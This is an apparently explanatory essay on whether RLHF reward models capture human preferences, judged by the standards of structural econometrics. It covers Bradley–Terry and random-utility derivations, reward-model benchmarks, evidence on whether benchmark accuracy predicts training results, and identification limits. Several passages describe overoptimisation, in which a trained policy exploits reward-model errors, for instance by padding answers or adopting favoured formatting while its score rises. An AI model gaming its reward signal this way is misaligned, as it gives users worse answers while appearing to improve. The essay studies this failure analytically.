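# Testing AI reward models by the validation standards of structural econometrics

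## What is a reward model, and what would count as capturing human preferences?

A reward model is a statistical model that gives a numerical score to an AI system's answer to a prompt. Developers fit it to people's judgments about which answers are better, then train the AI system to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers rely on it most when nobody can write a test for the right answer, for example when the question is which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder.

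Since the 1970s, economists have fitted nearly the same model to people's choices of transport, schooling and work. They meant to use it to predict the effects of rail lines and taxes that did not yet exist, so they had a practical reason to worry about whether it captured what people wanted or only reproduced their past choices. Developers of AI systems have a similar reason to worry, because they use a reward model's score to train a system towards answers that no annotator has seen.

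### From comparisons to a trained system

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual pipeline for a language model in three stages. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on good answers written by people. They then ask annotators to compare pairs of answers and fit a reward model to the results. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model. Developers use comparisons because most people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

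In one comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgments, the question was who the president of South Africa is. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political positions change. The annotator preferred the longer answer. To fit a reward model, the developer keeps the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but no reason for the choice. The annotator may have cared about accuracy, completeness, caution or all of these.

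Methods for collecting preferences vary. *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* (Lambert, 2026) shows interfaces that range from a thumbs-up button to side-by-side comparisons with a graded scale. Annotators for early versions of Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, while the public comparison site Chatbot Arena allowed ties. Most developers then reduce the grades to "chosen" and "rejected", which discards how strongly the annotator preferred one response. Annotators also follow instructions, often pages long, that outsiders normally don't see. The same annotator might therefore have chosen differently with another interface or other instructions.

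### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn comparisons into scores, a developer needs an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the reward of answer A to prompt x. The chance that an annotator prefers A to B is then the logistic function of the difference in rewards:

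P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

When the two rewards are equal, the chance that A is preferred is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. It rises to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3.

Fitting means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice developers minimise the average of the following loss over all comparisons:

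loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two answers, A and B, and 73 of them choose A. If the model scores A higher than B by 1, each choice of A adds 0.31 to the total loss and each choice of B adds 1.31, for an average loss of 0.58. With no gap between the scores, the average loss is 0.69. With a gap of 3, it rises to 0.86 because each choice of B now adds 3.05. The loss is lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1, so the size of the gap reflects how often people agree as well as which answer wins. Developers rarely collect a hundred judgments on one pair, so they rely on the model to pool evidence from similar prompts and answers.

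Adding 5 to both rewards doesn't change the formula's result, so comparisons can tell us only about differences in reward, not its absolute level. This is the simplest of several limits on what we can learn from choices.

The function r is usually a language model with its final layer replaced. As Liu and colleagues explain, developers swap the layer that predicts the next word for one that outputs a single number. The network turns a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers (4,096 in the language model LLaMA 7B, 8,192 in LLaMA 70B), and the reward is a weighted sum of that list. If the list stayed fixed, fitting the weights would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' lists. Developers normally retrain the whole network as well, which also adjusts the list to fit the comparisons.

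### Training on the score

In reinforcement learning, the language model that gives the answers is called a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. Rawat and Rust (2026) warn in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists use the same word for taxes, regulations and other acts of government. Here, "policy" has the reinforcement learning sense, and "intervention" means a change of rules by a government or firm.

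Developers train the policy to maximise

average reward − τ × (divergence from the starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the fine-tuned model it began as, and a larger τ penalizes that movement more heavily. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact solution, which multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by exp(r/τ) and rescales the results so that they add to one.

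A small τ can turn a modest preference among annotators into a near-certainty in the trained policy. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 1. When τ is 1, the trained policy gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, the same as the share of annotators who preferred it. When τ is 0.1, the odds in its favour rise to about 22,000 to 1. The same would happen if the difference in reward were an error in the reward model. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason for the penalty, because without it the policy can drift into answers that exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

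### The same formula from a theory of choice

The economist Daniel McFadden arrived at this formula by modelling how people travel. In Access Magazine, McFadden recalled being dissatisfied with the travel models of 1970, which treated flows between city zones rather like gravitational attraction and could not predict the effect of moving a bus route or opening a railway. McFadden proposed modelling individual travellers instead, assuming that each chooses the option that serves them best.

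In a random utility model, each option has a utility with two parts. The analyst can compute the part v from observed facts such as travel time and cost. The part ε covers everything about the person and the option that the analyst cannot see:

U(A) = v(A) + ε(A)

The person chooses A over B when U(A) exceeds U(B), or equivalently when ε(B) − ε(A) is smaller than v(A) − v(B). To get the probability of that choice, the analyst must assume a distribution for the unseen parts, ε(A) and ε(B). McFadden assumed that they are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of a value below t is exp(−exp(−t)).

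The rest is a short calculation. Let d stand for v(A) − v(B), and hold ε(A) at some value t. A wins if ε(B) is below t + d, which has probability exp(−exp(−t − d)). Now average over all values of t, weighting each by its Gumbel density, exp(−t) × exp(−exp(−t)). Substituting u for exp(−t) leaves the integral of exp(−u[1 + exp(−d)]) for u from zero to infinity, and that equals

1 / (1 + exp(−d))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with v in place of r. It follows because the difference between two such variables is logistic, as lecture notes from the University of Chicago (2023) state (the notes call the variables "Weibull", an older name in economics for the same distribution). *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) reports that when the unseen parts are independent and identically distributed, only the Gumbel distribution yields the general form of the formula, which covers choices among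 any number of options. If the unseen parts are normally distributed instead, the result is a different model, probit, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927.

So a reward model is a discrete choice model with a neural network as its utility function. The annotator chooses between two answers to a prompt, as the traveller chose between the bus and the car.

The derivation also shows what the randomness represents, which the formula alone does not. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), written by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences for the award of that year's economics prize, explains that psychologists took individual choice to be probabilistic in itself, whereas McFadden took each person's choice to be determinate and attributed the randomness to the analyst's ignorance. As McFadden points out, one person whose utilities vary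 at random from choice to choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but differing tastes. A 73% preference for answer A may therefore mean that every annotator wavers, or that 73% of them firmly want A and 27% firmly want B. With one judgment per person, the data look identical. The difference matters to a developer because always answering in the style of A might suit people who waver but would consistently disappoint the 27% who firmly want B.

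The scale of the rewards is equally ambiguous. In the Academy's version of the formula, every utility is multiplied by a parameter that shrinks as the spread of the unseen part of utility grows. A fitted reward gap of 1 could therefore reflect a strong preference among careless annotators or a mild one among careful annotators. The usual reward model sets the parameter to one, which doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

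### What economists mean by "structural"

McFadden's v was a weighted sum of named variables. Suppose a fitted travel model subtracts 0.04 from utility for every minute of travel and 0.4 for every dollar of cost. Then ten minutes are worth a dollar, and a commuter who is now evenly split between bus and car would take the bus 60% of the time if it became ten minutes faster. The model can predict this without anyone having observed the faster bus, provided the weight on a minute stays at 0.04 when the timetable changes.

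A quantity with that kind of stability is called structural. *Structural Models* (Galiani and Pantano, 2021) defines structure as invariance to changes in the environment and traces the definition to Jacob Marschak in 1953 and Leonid Hurwicz in 1962. Marschak belonged to the Cowles Commission, the research group that, according to *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (Heckman, 1999), gave economics the idea of parameters that stay the same when a government intervenes. A parameter is structural only relative to some set of changes. For example, a weight on travel time might stay the same under a new timetable but change once phones let people work on the bus.

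The best-known argument for caring about this is Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). The large forecasting models of the period predicted the next few quarters well, and governments also used them to compare interventions. Lucas argued that the forecasting record was no evidence that the models could compare interventions, because the fitted relations summarised how people and firms behaved under the existing rules, and sensible people behave differently when the rules change. For example, earlier estimates of the effect of an investment tax credit had implicitly treated the credit as permanent. Lucas calculated that a credit that comes and goes could move investment about seven times as much, because firms would hurry to buy while it lasted. Under milder assumptions, the factor was still about 4.5. The firms in this calculation have the same technology and desire for profit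 throughout, but the relation between credit and investment, which the economists had fitted, changes.

When the approach works, it allows predictions that no record of past behaviour could supply. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been so high and steady that there was little past variation to learn from. When economists estimated what Danish drivers want from cars and simulated other tax rates, they found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. This result holds in the model but may not hold in Denmark. Economists have often failed to meet their own standard. Heckman judged the approach's empirical record "at best, mixed", and said economic data had yielded few parameters that stayed stable.

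Reward models need stability of this sort because training a policy on the score changes the conditions. The annotators compared answers from one policy, and the developer then uses the fitted function to train another policy, which gives different answers. Lucas's original problem would arise if annotators judged differently once the answers, the instructions or their own expectations had changed. A reward model can also fail when annotators judge as before, if the fitted function happened to match their judgments only on the kinds of answer in the data.

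### Three things that "capturing preferences" can mean

A developer who says that a reward model captures human preferences may have any of three achievements in mind.

The most modest standard for capturing human preferences is predicting recorded choices. Given new pairs of answers like those in its training data, judged by similar annotators, the model usually scores the chosen answer higher. Developers can measure this easily, and often do. Lambert calls this kind of accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because the developer ultimately wants a good policy.

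A more demanding aim, and the one by which a structural econometrician would judge whether the model is right, is to recover the function that generated the choices. Suppose that in the comparison data every extra 100 words in an answer bring one extra useful fact. One reward model adds a point per 100 words and another adds a point per fact. They fit the data equally well and make the same predictions on held-out pairs of the same kind. Training then produces a policy whose answers are 300 words longer than before but contain no additional facts. The word-counting model predicts that annotators will prefer the longer answers 95% of the time, and the fact-counting model predicts 50%. At most one of them has recovered what drove the annotators' choices.

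The last aim is to recover intended preferences, the ones people want the AI system to be guided by. Suppose the annotators were in a hurry and did reward length. The word-counting model then describes their choices correctly and predicts their future ones, but a policy trained on it will pad its answers, which neither the annotators nor the developer wanted. Lambert raises several ways in which recorded choices might differ from intentions, including that paid annotators may not choose as users would and may follow their own values where the instructions ask for something else. Progress on one aim can even make a model worse on another. A reward model that matched the intended preferences perfectly would mispredict the hurried choices, so it would be less accurate on held-out comparisons than the word-counting model.

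Economists have developed five kinds of check on models of this type, and they do not all bear on the same aim:

- In an identification analysis, the economist works out mathematically whether only one set of preferences could have produced the observed choices, given the model's assumptions.
- In an overidentification test, the economist checks relations that the data must satisfy if the model is right, beyond those needed to estimate it.
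- In a specification test, the economist tests one particular assumption of the model, usually against a stated alternative.
- In a counterfactual prediction on a non-random holdout, the economist predicts choices under conditions absent from the fitting data and compares the prediction with what people chose.
- In a policy experiment, which for AI means training or deploying a system on the reward model, the developer measures with people whether the predicted improvement occurs.

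## How are reward models evaluated now, and do the scores predict the results of training?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on pairs of answers that they kept out of fitting, which is a simpler test than any of these checks. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher score, so random guessing gives about 50%.

The easiest way to get test pairs is to set aside a random share of the comparison data. Those pairs come from the same source as the training data, so accuracy on them is weak evidence of how the model would do elsewhere. Disagreement among annotators also limits accuracy. If 73% of annotators prefer the better answer in every pair, a reward model with correct rewards will match only 73% of individual judgments. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, put the accuracy ceiling for older test sets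 of this kind at 60 to 70%.

### How benchmarks build their pairs

Lambert and colleagues' benchmark has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. They wanted the chosen answer to be better for a reason that anyone could check, so that a good reward model could score 100%. In the coding pairs, the chosen answer is correct code and the rejected one has a bug. In most of the safety pairs, the chosen answer refuses a dangerous request, but in some the rejected answer refuses a harmless question because it contains an alarming word. Many of the easy chat pairs compare a strong language model's answer with a weak one's. The hard chat pairs include rejected answers that look good but respond to a slightly different question.

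A high score on RewardBench means that a reward model's rankings match the benchmark builders' judgments about which answer is right, rather than annotators' recorded choices. RewardBench is therefore closer to a test of intended preferences, but only for questions where one answer is clearly better. A developer can't learn much from it about which of two good poems people would like more.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the test harder in *RewardBench 2*. Most of their 1,865 prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25% of those right. About 70% of the prompts are questions from real users that earlier tests had not included. To get wrong answers to factual questions, the team prompted some language models to add subtle errors, and kept an answer only if two other models both labelled it accurate or both labelled it inaccurate. For instruction following,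 they added constraints that a program can check, such as "Answer without the letter u". They also included questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without scoring red far above green. Leading models from the first benchmark scored 20 or more points lower on the second.

Newer benchmarks mostly keep the format but change how the answers differ. RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark that *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) still uses, tests whether a reward model can detect small content errors when the answers' style is misleading. *RMGAP* (2026) has 1,097 items, each with four answers in different styles. Each answer comes with three differently worded prompts that make it the preferred one, so a reward model that always favours the same style will score poorly. *LegalRewardBench*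 (2026) measures pairwise accuracy on legal answers. It presents each pair in both orders when the reward model is a language model that reads both answers together, because such models can favour an answer for its position.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers. For each pair, a language model wrote one answer to meet a particular user's criteria and another to avoid them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but on the user's own criteria, the answers written to meet them averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the others about 1.5.

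The table gives the best scores that recent papers report. Three of them come from *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested general-purpose language models as judges in February 2026. Stronger models have appeared since, so these are probably not the best scores possible today.

| Test | Guessing | Best reported score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 50% | 95.0% | *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) |
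| RewardBench 2, sets of four answers | 25% | 84.1% | Malik and colleagues |
| RewardBench 2, split into pairs | 50% | 93.4% | Lai and colleagues |
| HelpSteer3, annotators' judgments | 50% | 79.9% | Lai and colleagues |
| PPE Preference, people's recorded preferences | 50% | 69.8% | Lai and colleagues |
| Personalized RewardBench, best subject area | 50% | 75.9% | Ma and colleagues |

The scores are lower where the label is a real person's choice, as expected if people disagree. High scores on the first RewardBench also warrant some caution. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, the developers of Skywork-Reward, a popular reward model, removed 4,957 pairs from the training data for a later version because those pairs overlapped with the benchmark's prompts.

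### Do more accurate reward models train better policies?

Developers mostly want a reward model's accuracy to predict how well a policy will perform before they pay to train it. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that researchers have doubted that it does. Whether accuracy predicts performance seems to depend on how strongly the developer optimizes the policy against the reward model.

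The mildest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Malik and colleagues tried this with 113 reward models and 16 answers per prompt, using tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87.

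The relation was much weaker for reinforcement learning. The same team trained policies on 17 reward models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on a set of nine tests. Poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that averaged around 60 on the tests. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped. These had started from a different language model than the policy had, and Malik and colleagues concluded that sharing a starting model mattered more than the benchmark score. They advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own language model rather than use that reward model itself.

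*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench went with worse results after training.

Lai and colleagues give the clearest example of two reward models that score almost the same on benchmarks but train very different policies. Both were generative reward models, language models that write out a comparison of two answers and then name the better one. Qwen3-14B scored 74.1% on HelpSteer3, 87.9% on RewardBench 2 and 65.2% on PPE Preference, while RRM-32B scored 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1%. A developer choosing by these scores would have had no reason to avoid RRM-32B.

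The team then used each reward model to train the same starting policy with the same settings. The policy earned +1 when the reward model judged its answer better than a reference answer, and −1 otherwise. Its reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the reward model, the policy's average score on eight tests, ranging from competition maths to conversation, rose from 53.9 to 59.1. With RRM-32B, the average collapsed. Researchers use the term overoptimisation when the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls.

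Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the written comparisons. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One answer is kind and uses bullet points, while the other is clinical and scolding. A reward model picks the kind answer, but its written reason is that bullet points are easier to read. The verdict is correct, but a policy trained on it might learn to write bullet points. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. On RewardBench 2, the figures were 37% and 20%. This resembles the earlier example of the word-counting and fact-counting models, which agree on the recorded pairs but disagree once training has changed the answers.

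Across the reward models that the team used for training, accuracy on the three benchmarks correlated with the policy's final performance at only 0.22 to 0.38. The share of verdicts that were right for the right reason correlated with it at 0.92 to 0.96. I would not put much weight on the exact values. The team used only a handful of reward models, and all of them scored between 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3, too narrow a range for accuracy to predict much. The team had also trained some of them specifically to give better reasons. One language model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them, although it mostly agreed with human annotators in a check of 53 cases.

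A comparison within the study is harder to attribute to other causes. When the team trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model for accuracy alone, its score on RewardBench 2 rose from 82.7% to 89.2%. The policy trained with the higher-scoring version averaged 57.6, slightly below the 58.1 for the policy trained with the original.

Ma and colleagues are more optimistic about their own benchmark, which they call a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy. Their rank correlations are 0.26 for best-of-N sampling and 0.37 for PPO. That is better than the older personalised benchmarks they compared, which reached at most 0.14, but it rests on six reward models:

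| Reward model | Average accuracy | Policy's score after PPO | Rank after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.333 | 1 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.142 | 4 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.165 | 3 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.093 | 5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.077 | 6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.329 | 2 |

The least accurate reward model, which did little better than guessing, trained the second-best policy. Dropping it raises the rank correlation for PPO from 0.37 to 0.9. With six models, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so the data are compatible with both no relation and a fairly strong one. The narrow confidence intervals that Ma and colleagues report describe how precisely they measured each model's accuracy. Testing each model on a thousand pairs doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from correlating only six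 models.

The training was also unusually aggressive, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Two of the six policies ended up worse than the untrained one, which averaged 0.136. The ranking might have been different with the penalty.

### Why accuracy and training value come apart

Accuracy gives every pair of answers the same weight. But training raises the probability of the answers that score highest, so a few errors at the top of the ranking can affect the result of training more than thousands of errors further down.

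Suppose there are 100 possible answers to a prompt, from best to worst, and the starting model gives each equally often. One reward model puts the worst answer at the top but ranks the other 99 correctly. It gets 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 98%. Another reward model puts the best answer at the top and scores the other 99 at random, so its accuracy is about 51%. Suppose we train a policy on each, with τ (the weight on the penalty) at 0.1, and each reward model scores its top answer at least one point above the rest. Both policies will give their reward model's top answer more than 99% of the time, so the policy trained on the more accurate reward model will almost always give the worst answer, and the other policy will almost always give the best.

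Real reward models are less extreme, but the example helps explain why accuracy predicts best-of-N sampling better than PPO. Picking the best of 16 answers exposes only errors on answers the starting model already gives fairly often, but reinforcement learning can push the policy towards answers it would almost never have given before.

Where an error sits in the ranking is only part of the story. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which errors change the course of training and in which direction. They analysed policy gradient methods, the family of algorithms that includes PPO. In the simplest version of their model, the push that training gives to an answer is

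probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's current average reward)

Training therefore favours answers that score above average, and it favours them more if the policy already gives them often. Several consequences follow:

- An error is usually harmless if the wrong score is still below the policy's average, because the answer won't gain probability anyway. The exception is when the answer was the best one available.
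- An error is also harmless if the policy almost never gives the answer.
- An error is harmful if a bad answer scores above the best one, since the policy may end up giving the bad answer.
- An error can be harmful even when the bad answer scores only moderately well. If the policy gives that answer often, training may get stuck on it for a long time before finding anything better.
- An error can be helpful if it gives a low score to a mediocre answer that the policy gives often, because this stops the policy from settling there.

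An example shows how an error in the reward model can speed up training. In one of their simulations, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8, and all others have −1. Suppose the policy starts by giving the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30% of the time. The average reward is then −0.44. The push towards an answer is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. That is 0.01 × 1.44, or about 0.014, for the best answer and 0.30 × 1.24, or about 0.37, for the mediocre one. The mediocre answer gets 26 times the push and soon crowds out the best one. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the average falls to −0.98 and only the best answer scores above it. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the best answer starts out rare enough.

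The proofs assume a much simpler policy than a language model, so the team also ran experiments. They trained four small language models on 13 reward models each and used a separate reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They then compared ordinary accuracy with a version that doesn't count a wrongly ranked pair as an error if the rejected answer scores below the policy's average. The second measure usually predicted the results better, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 in the main experiments and was sometimes negative.

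They also found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the results of training much less well than accuracy on examples drawn from the data used to train the policy. They suggest this is because a benchmark often lacks the prompts and answers that matter for a particular training run. A reward model could do well on the benchmark's maths problems and still overrate some kind of answer that the policy often gives to its training prompts. I find this explanation plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it. When the team weighted each pair of answers by how likely the policy was to give them, the predictions did not consistently improve.

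Shang and colleagues also point out that rankings carry only coarse information about rewards. Accuracy measures which answer scores higher but not by how much, although training depends on the size of the gap. Earlier work by several of the same researchers showed that even when a reward model ranks answers correctly, training can be slow if the scores are all nearly the same. A developer could check the gaps by measuring calibration, or how closely the probabilities implied by the scores match how often the answers are preferred. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) did this on RewardBench 2 and found that well-calibrated reward models also tended to be accurate, but some did well on only one of the two measures.

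### What accuracy is good for

Accuracy is still useful because a developer can measure it on a few thousand pairs without training a policy, and anyone with the same reward model and pairs can repeat the test. A training run costs far more, and its result depends on the algorithm, the settings and the starting policy as well as the reward model.

In the PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues, accuracy roughly identified the worst reward models but couldn't separate the decent ones from the good ones. It can also show where a model is weak. Scores on the maths part of RewardBench 2 were especially good at predicting which reward models would select good answers to maths and coding problems. Malik and colleagues call accuracy "a prerequisite" for good RLHF training, but not a sufficient condition.

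The best evidence in favour of accuracy comes from LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, which describes the same project that found the reversal on RewardBench. On pairs labelled with real people's preferences, accuracy predicted how well human voters would like the trained policies better than any other measure the project tried. The two findings are compatible if the choice of pairs matters as much as the accuracy itself. However, the training was closer to best-of-N sampling than to PPO, so it had less opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors. As LMArena's *preference proxy evaluations* explains, the developers used each reward model to select the highest-scoring answers from those the starting model had already written, then trained on that selection.

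Some developers now report both benchmark scores and training results. *RightDiff* (2026), which proposes a new way to train generative reward models, evaluates them on RewardBench and RM-Bench and then tests whether they can improve a policy.

### Evaluating rewards without training a policy

Training a policy is also an imperfect test of a reward model. Wang, Ou and colleagues argue in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (AAAI, 2026) that unstable training can make a good reward model look bad. They propose a test that sits between accuracy on pairs and a full training run.

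Their method starts from recorded pairs of behaviour, one preferred and one rejected, and assumes that an expert produced all the preferred behaviour. The researchers first fit a policy that imitates the rejected behaviour. They then improve it in steps towards the expert's, using an update rule that, under their assumptions, makes each policy better than the last. This gives a sequence of policies ordered from worst to best. The reward model scores the behaviour of each policy, and the researchers compute the rank correlation between the order of its scores and the known order. They can reuse the same sequence for any number of reward models.

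Wang and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot and on a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key and open a door. They knew the true reward in both, so they could corrupt it on purpose. In the grid world, the true reward scored 0.98 on their measure. Adding a small bonus for visiting an irrelevant square reduced the score to 0.64, a large bonus reduced it to 0.48, and a constant reward scored −0.94. An existing measure based on pairwise comparisons detected only the constant reward, and gave 1.0 to the true reward and both corrupted versions.

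Ranking several policies can reveal faults that comparisons between a good and a bad one miss. But the study did not test the method on a language model, where the assumption of a single expert would be hard to defend because the preferred answers in a typical dataset come from many sources, and some are only the better of two poor answers. Wang and colleagues warn that a high score supports a reward model only within the range of behaviour in the data. The ranked policies go no further than the preferred behaviour, but reinforcement learning can push a policy beyond it, to answers unlike any that the annotators compared.

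## Can comparisons between answers identify a reward function?

Every measure in the previous section starts from a reward model that a developer has already fitted. An economist would first ask whether any amount of comparison data could identify a single reward function. Two reward functions are observationally equivalent if they give the same probability to every choice that the data could contain, so no test on those data can distinguish them, however large the sample. The word-counting and fact-counting reward models were equivalent until training produced answers in which the number of words no longer tracked the number of facts.

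An economist can look for such ambiguities before anyone collects data by asking what would remain unknown even with unlimited data. Comparisons between answers have at least four sources of ambiguity, some much more harmful than others.

### A constant for every prompt

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so a developer could add 5 to every reward for one prompt and subtract 3 from every reward for another without changing any predicted comparison.

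Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt is harmless when a developer trains a policy on single answers. The constant multiplies the probabilities of all those answers by the same factor, and rescaling them to add to one removes that factor. Best-of-N sampling also picks the same answer with or without the constant.

It does matter when someone compares scores across prompts. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives a small example about whether to keep or replace an engine. The engine's mileage represents the prompt, and the two actions represent answers. Rawat trains a policy on the true rewards with τ at 0.5, then calculates the rewards that policy implies, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

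| Mileage | Action | True reward | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Low | Replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High | Keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High | Replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

The gap between keeping and replacing the engine is 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage in both columns, so both predict the same comparisons. But keeping the engine is actually worth more at low mileage than at high mileage, and the implied rewards reverse that ranking.

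A reward model's scores for each prompt have some overall level, but comparing answers to the same prompt doesn't determine it. This becomes a problem when a developer uses a single cut-off score for all prompts to filter training data or to decide which answers a person should check. Annotators could supply the missing information by rating answers on an absolute scale or comparing answers to different prompts, provided they apply the same standard to a poem as to a tax question.

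### Strength of preference and consistency of choice

In the random utility model, a fitted gap also combines how much people care with how consistently they choose. From the data, we can estimate only the true gap divided by σ, the spread of the random part of utility.

If σ is the same everywhere, not knowing its value matters little, since doubling both τ and every reward leaves the trained policy unchanged. If σ varies, however, a standard reward model can distort the relative sizes of reward gaps. Suppose the better of two programs and the better of two poems each have a true reward 2 higher than the alternative, but annotators judge programs with σ = 1 and poems with σ = 2. They choose the better program 88% of the time and the better poem 73% of the time, so the reward model assigns gaps of 2 and 1. If the starting model is equally likely to produce either answer in each pair and τ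 is 0.5, the trained policy will favour the better program at odds of 55 to 1 and the better poem at only 7 to 1.

Some inconsistency is useful because perfectly consistent choices reveal only how an annotator ranks the outcomes, not how much better one is than another. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a bet with an even chance of winning or losing. Losing is worth −10 and declining the bet is worth 0. If winning is worth 11, the bet is worth taking on average, and if winning is worth 9, it isn't. In both cases, a perfectly consistent annotator who compares the outcomes will prefer winning to declining and declining to losing, so these comparisons can't show whether the bet is worth taking.

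With Bradley–Terry randomness, the two cases differ only slightly. In 100,000 comparisons between winning and declining, about 2 would favor declining if winning were worth 11, and about 12 would if it were worth 9. Even when data can identify a reward in principle, a sample of realistic size may provide very little information about it.

### Features that always occur together

The ambiguity most likely to damage a trained policy comes from features that always occur together in the data. Suppose that in a set of comparisons, accurate answers always sound confident and inaccurate ones always sound hesitant. Annotators choose the accurate, confident answer 88% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 2. If accuracy is worth a points and confidence b points, the data determine only that a + b = 2.

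One reward model might assign 1.5 points for accuracy and 0.5 for confidence, and another 0.5 and 1.5. Both have the same loss on the training data and the same accuracy on a random holdout. If a policy then produces two new kinds of answer, one accurate but hesitant and the other inaccurate but confident, the first model scores them 1.5 and 0.5 and predicts that 73% of annotators will prefer the accurate one. The second model reverses the scores and predicts 27%. More comparisons like those in the training data would not show which prediction is right.

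A few comparisons between accurate, hesitant answers and confident, wrong ones would separate the value of accuracy (a) from the value of confidence (b). If 62% of annotators preferred the accurate, hesitant answer, a − b would be about 0.5. Since a + b = 2, accuracy would be worth about 1.25 and confidence about 0.75. A hundred such judgments would rule out both of the original models. But the developer has to suspect that tone matters and have someone write confident, wrong answers, and there may be many other pairs of features that nobody has thought to separate.

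When features go together in real data, there are usually some exceptions. If one comparison in a thousand is an exception, a dataset of 100,000 has only about 100 that help separate the features' effects on reward. Rawat concludes that Bradley–Terry and DPO identify differences in reward only for the kinds of comparison that the data cover.

### Rewards now and rewards later

So far, no choice has affected later ones. In a long conversation or a task with many steps, each action an AI system takes changes the situation in which it chooses the next. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning infer rewards from such sequences of actions, and economists do nearly the same in what they call dynamic discrete choice. Someone who plans ahead chooses an action for its immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to, and an observer can see only the effect of their sum.

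Rawat and Rust give a formula for rewards that an observer cannot tell apart:

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the action leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The function h can assign any number to each state. Changing a reward in this way is called reward shaping. The new reward adds an expected bonus for reaching a state and subtracts the bonus when the person acts there. Over a whole sequence the bonuses cancel, except for −h at the starting state, which no choice can affect, so the best behaviour stays the same.

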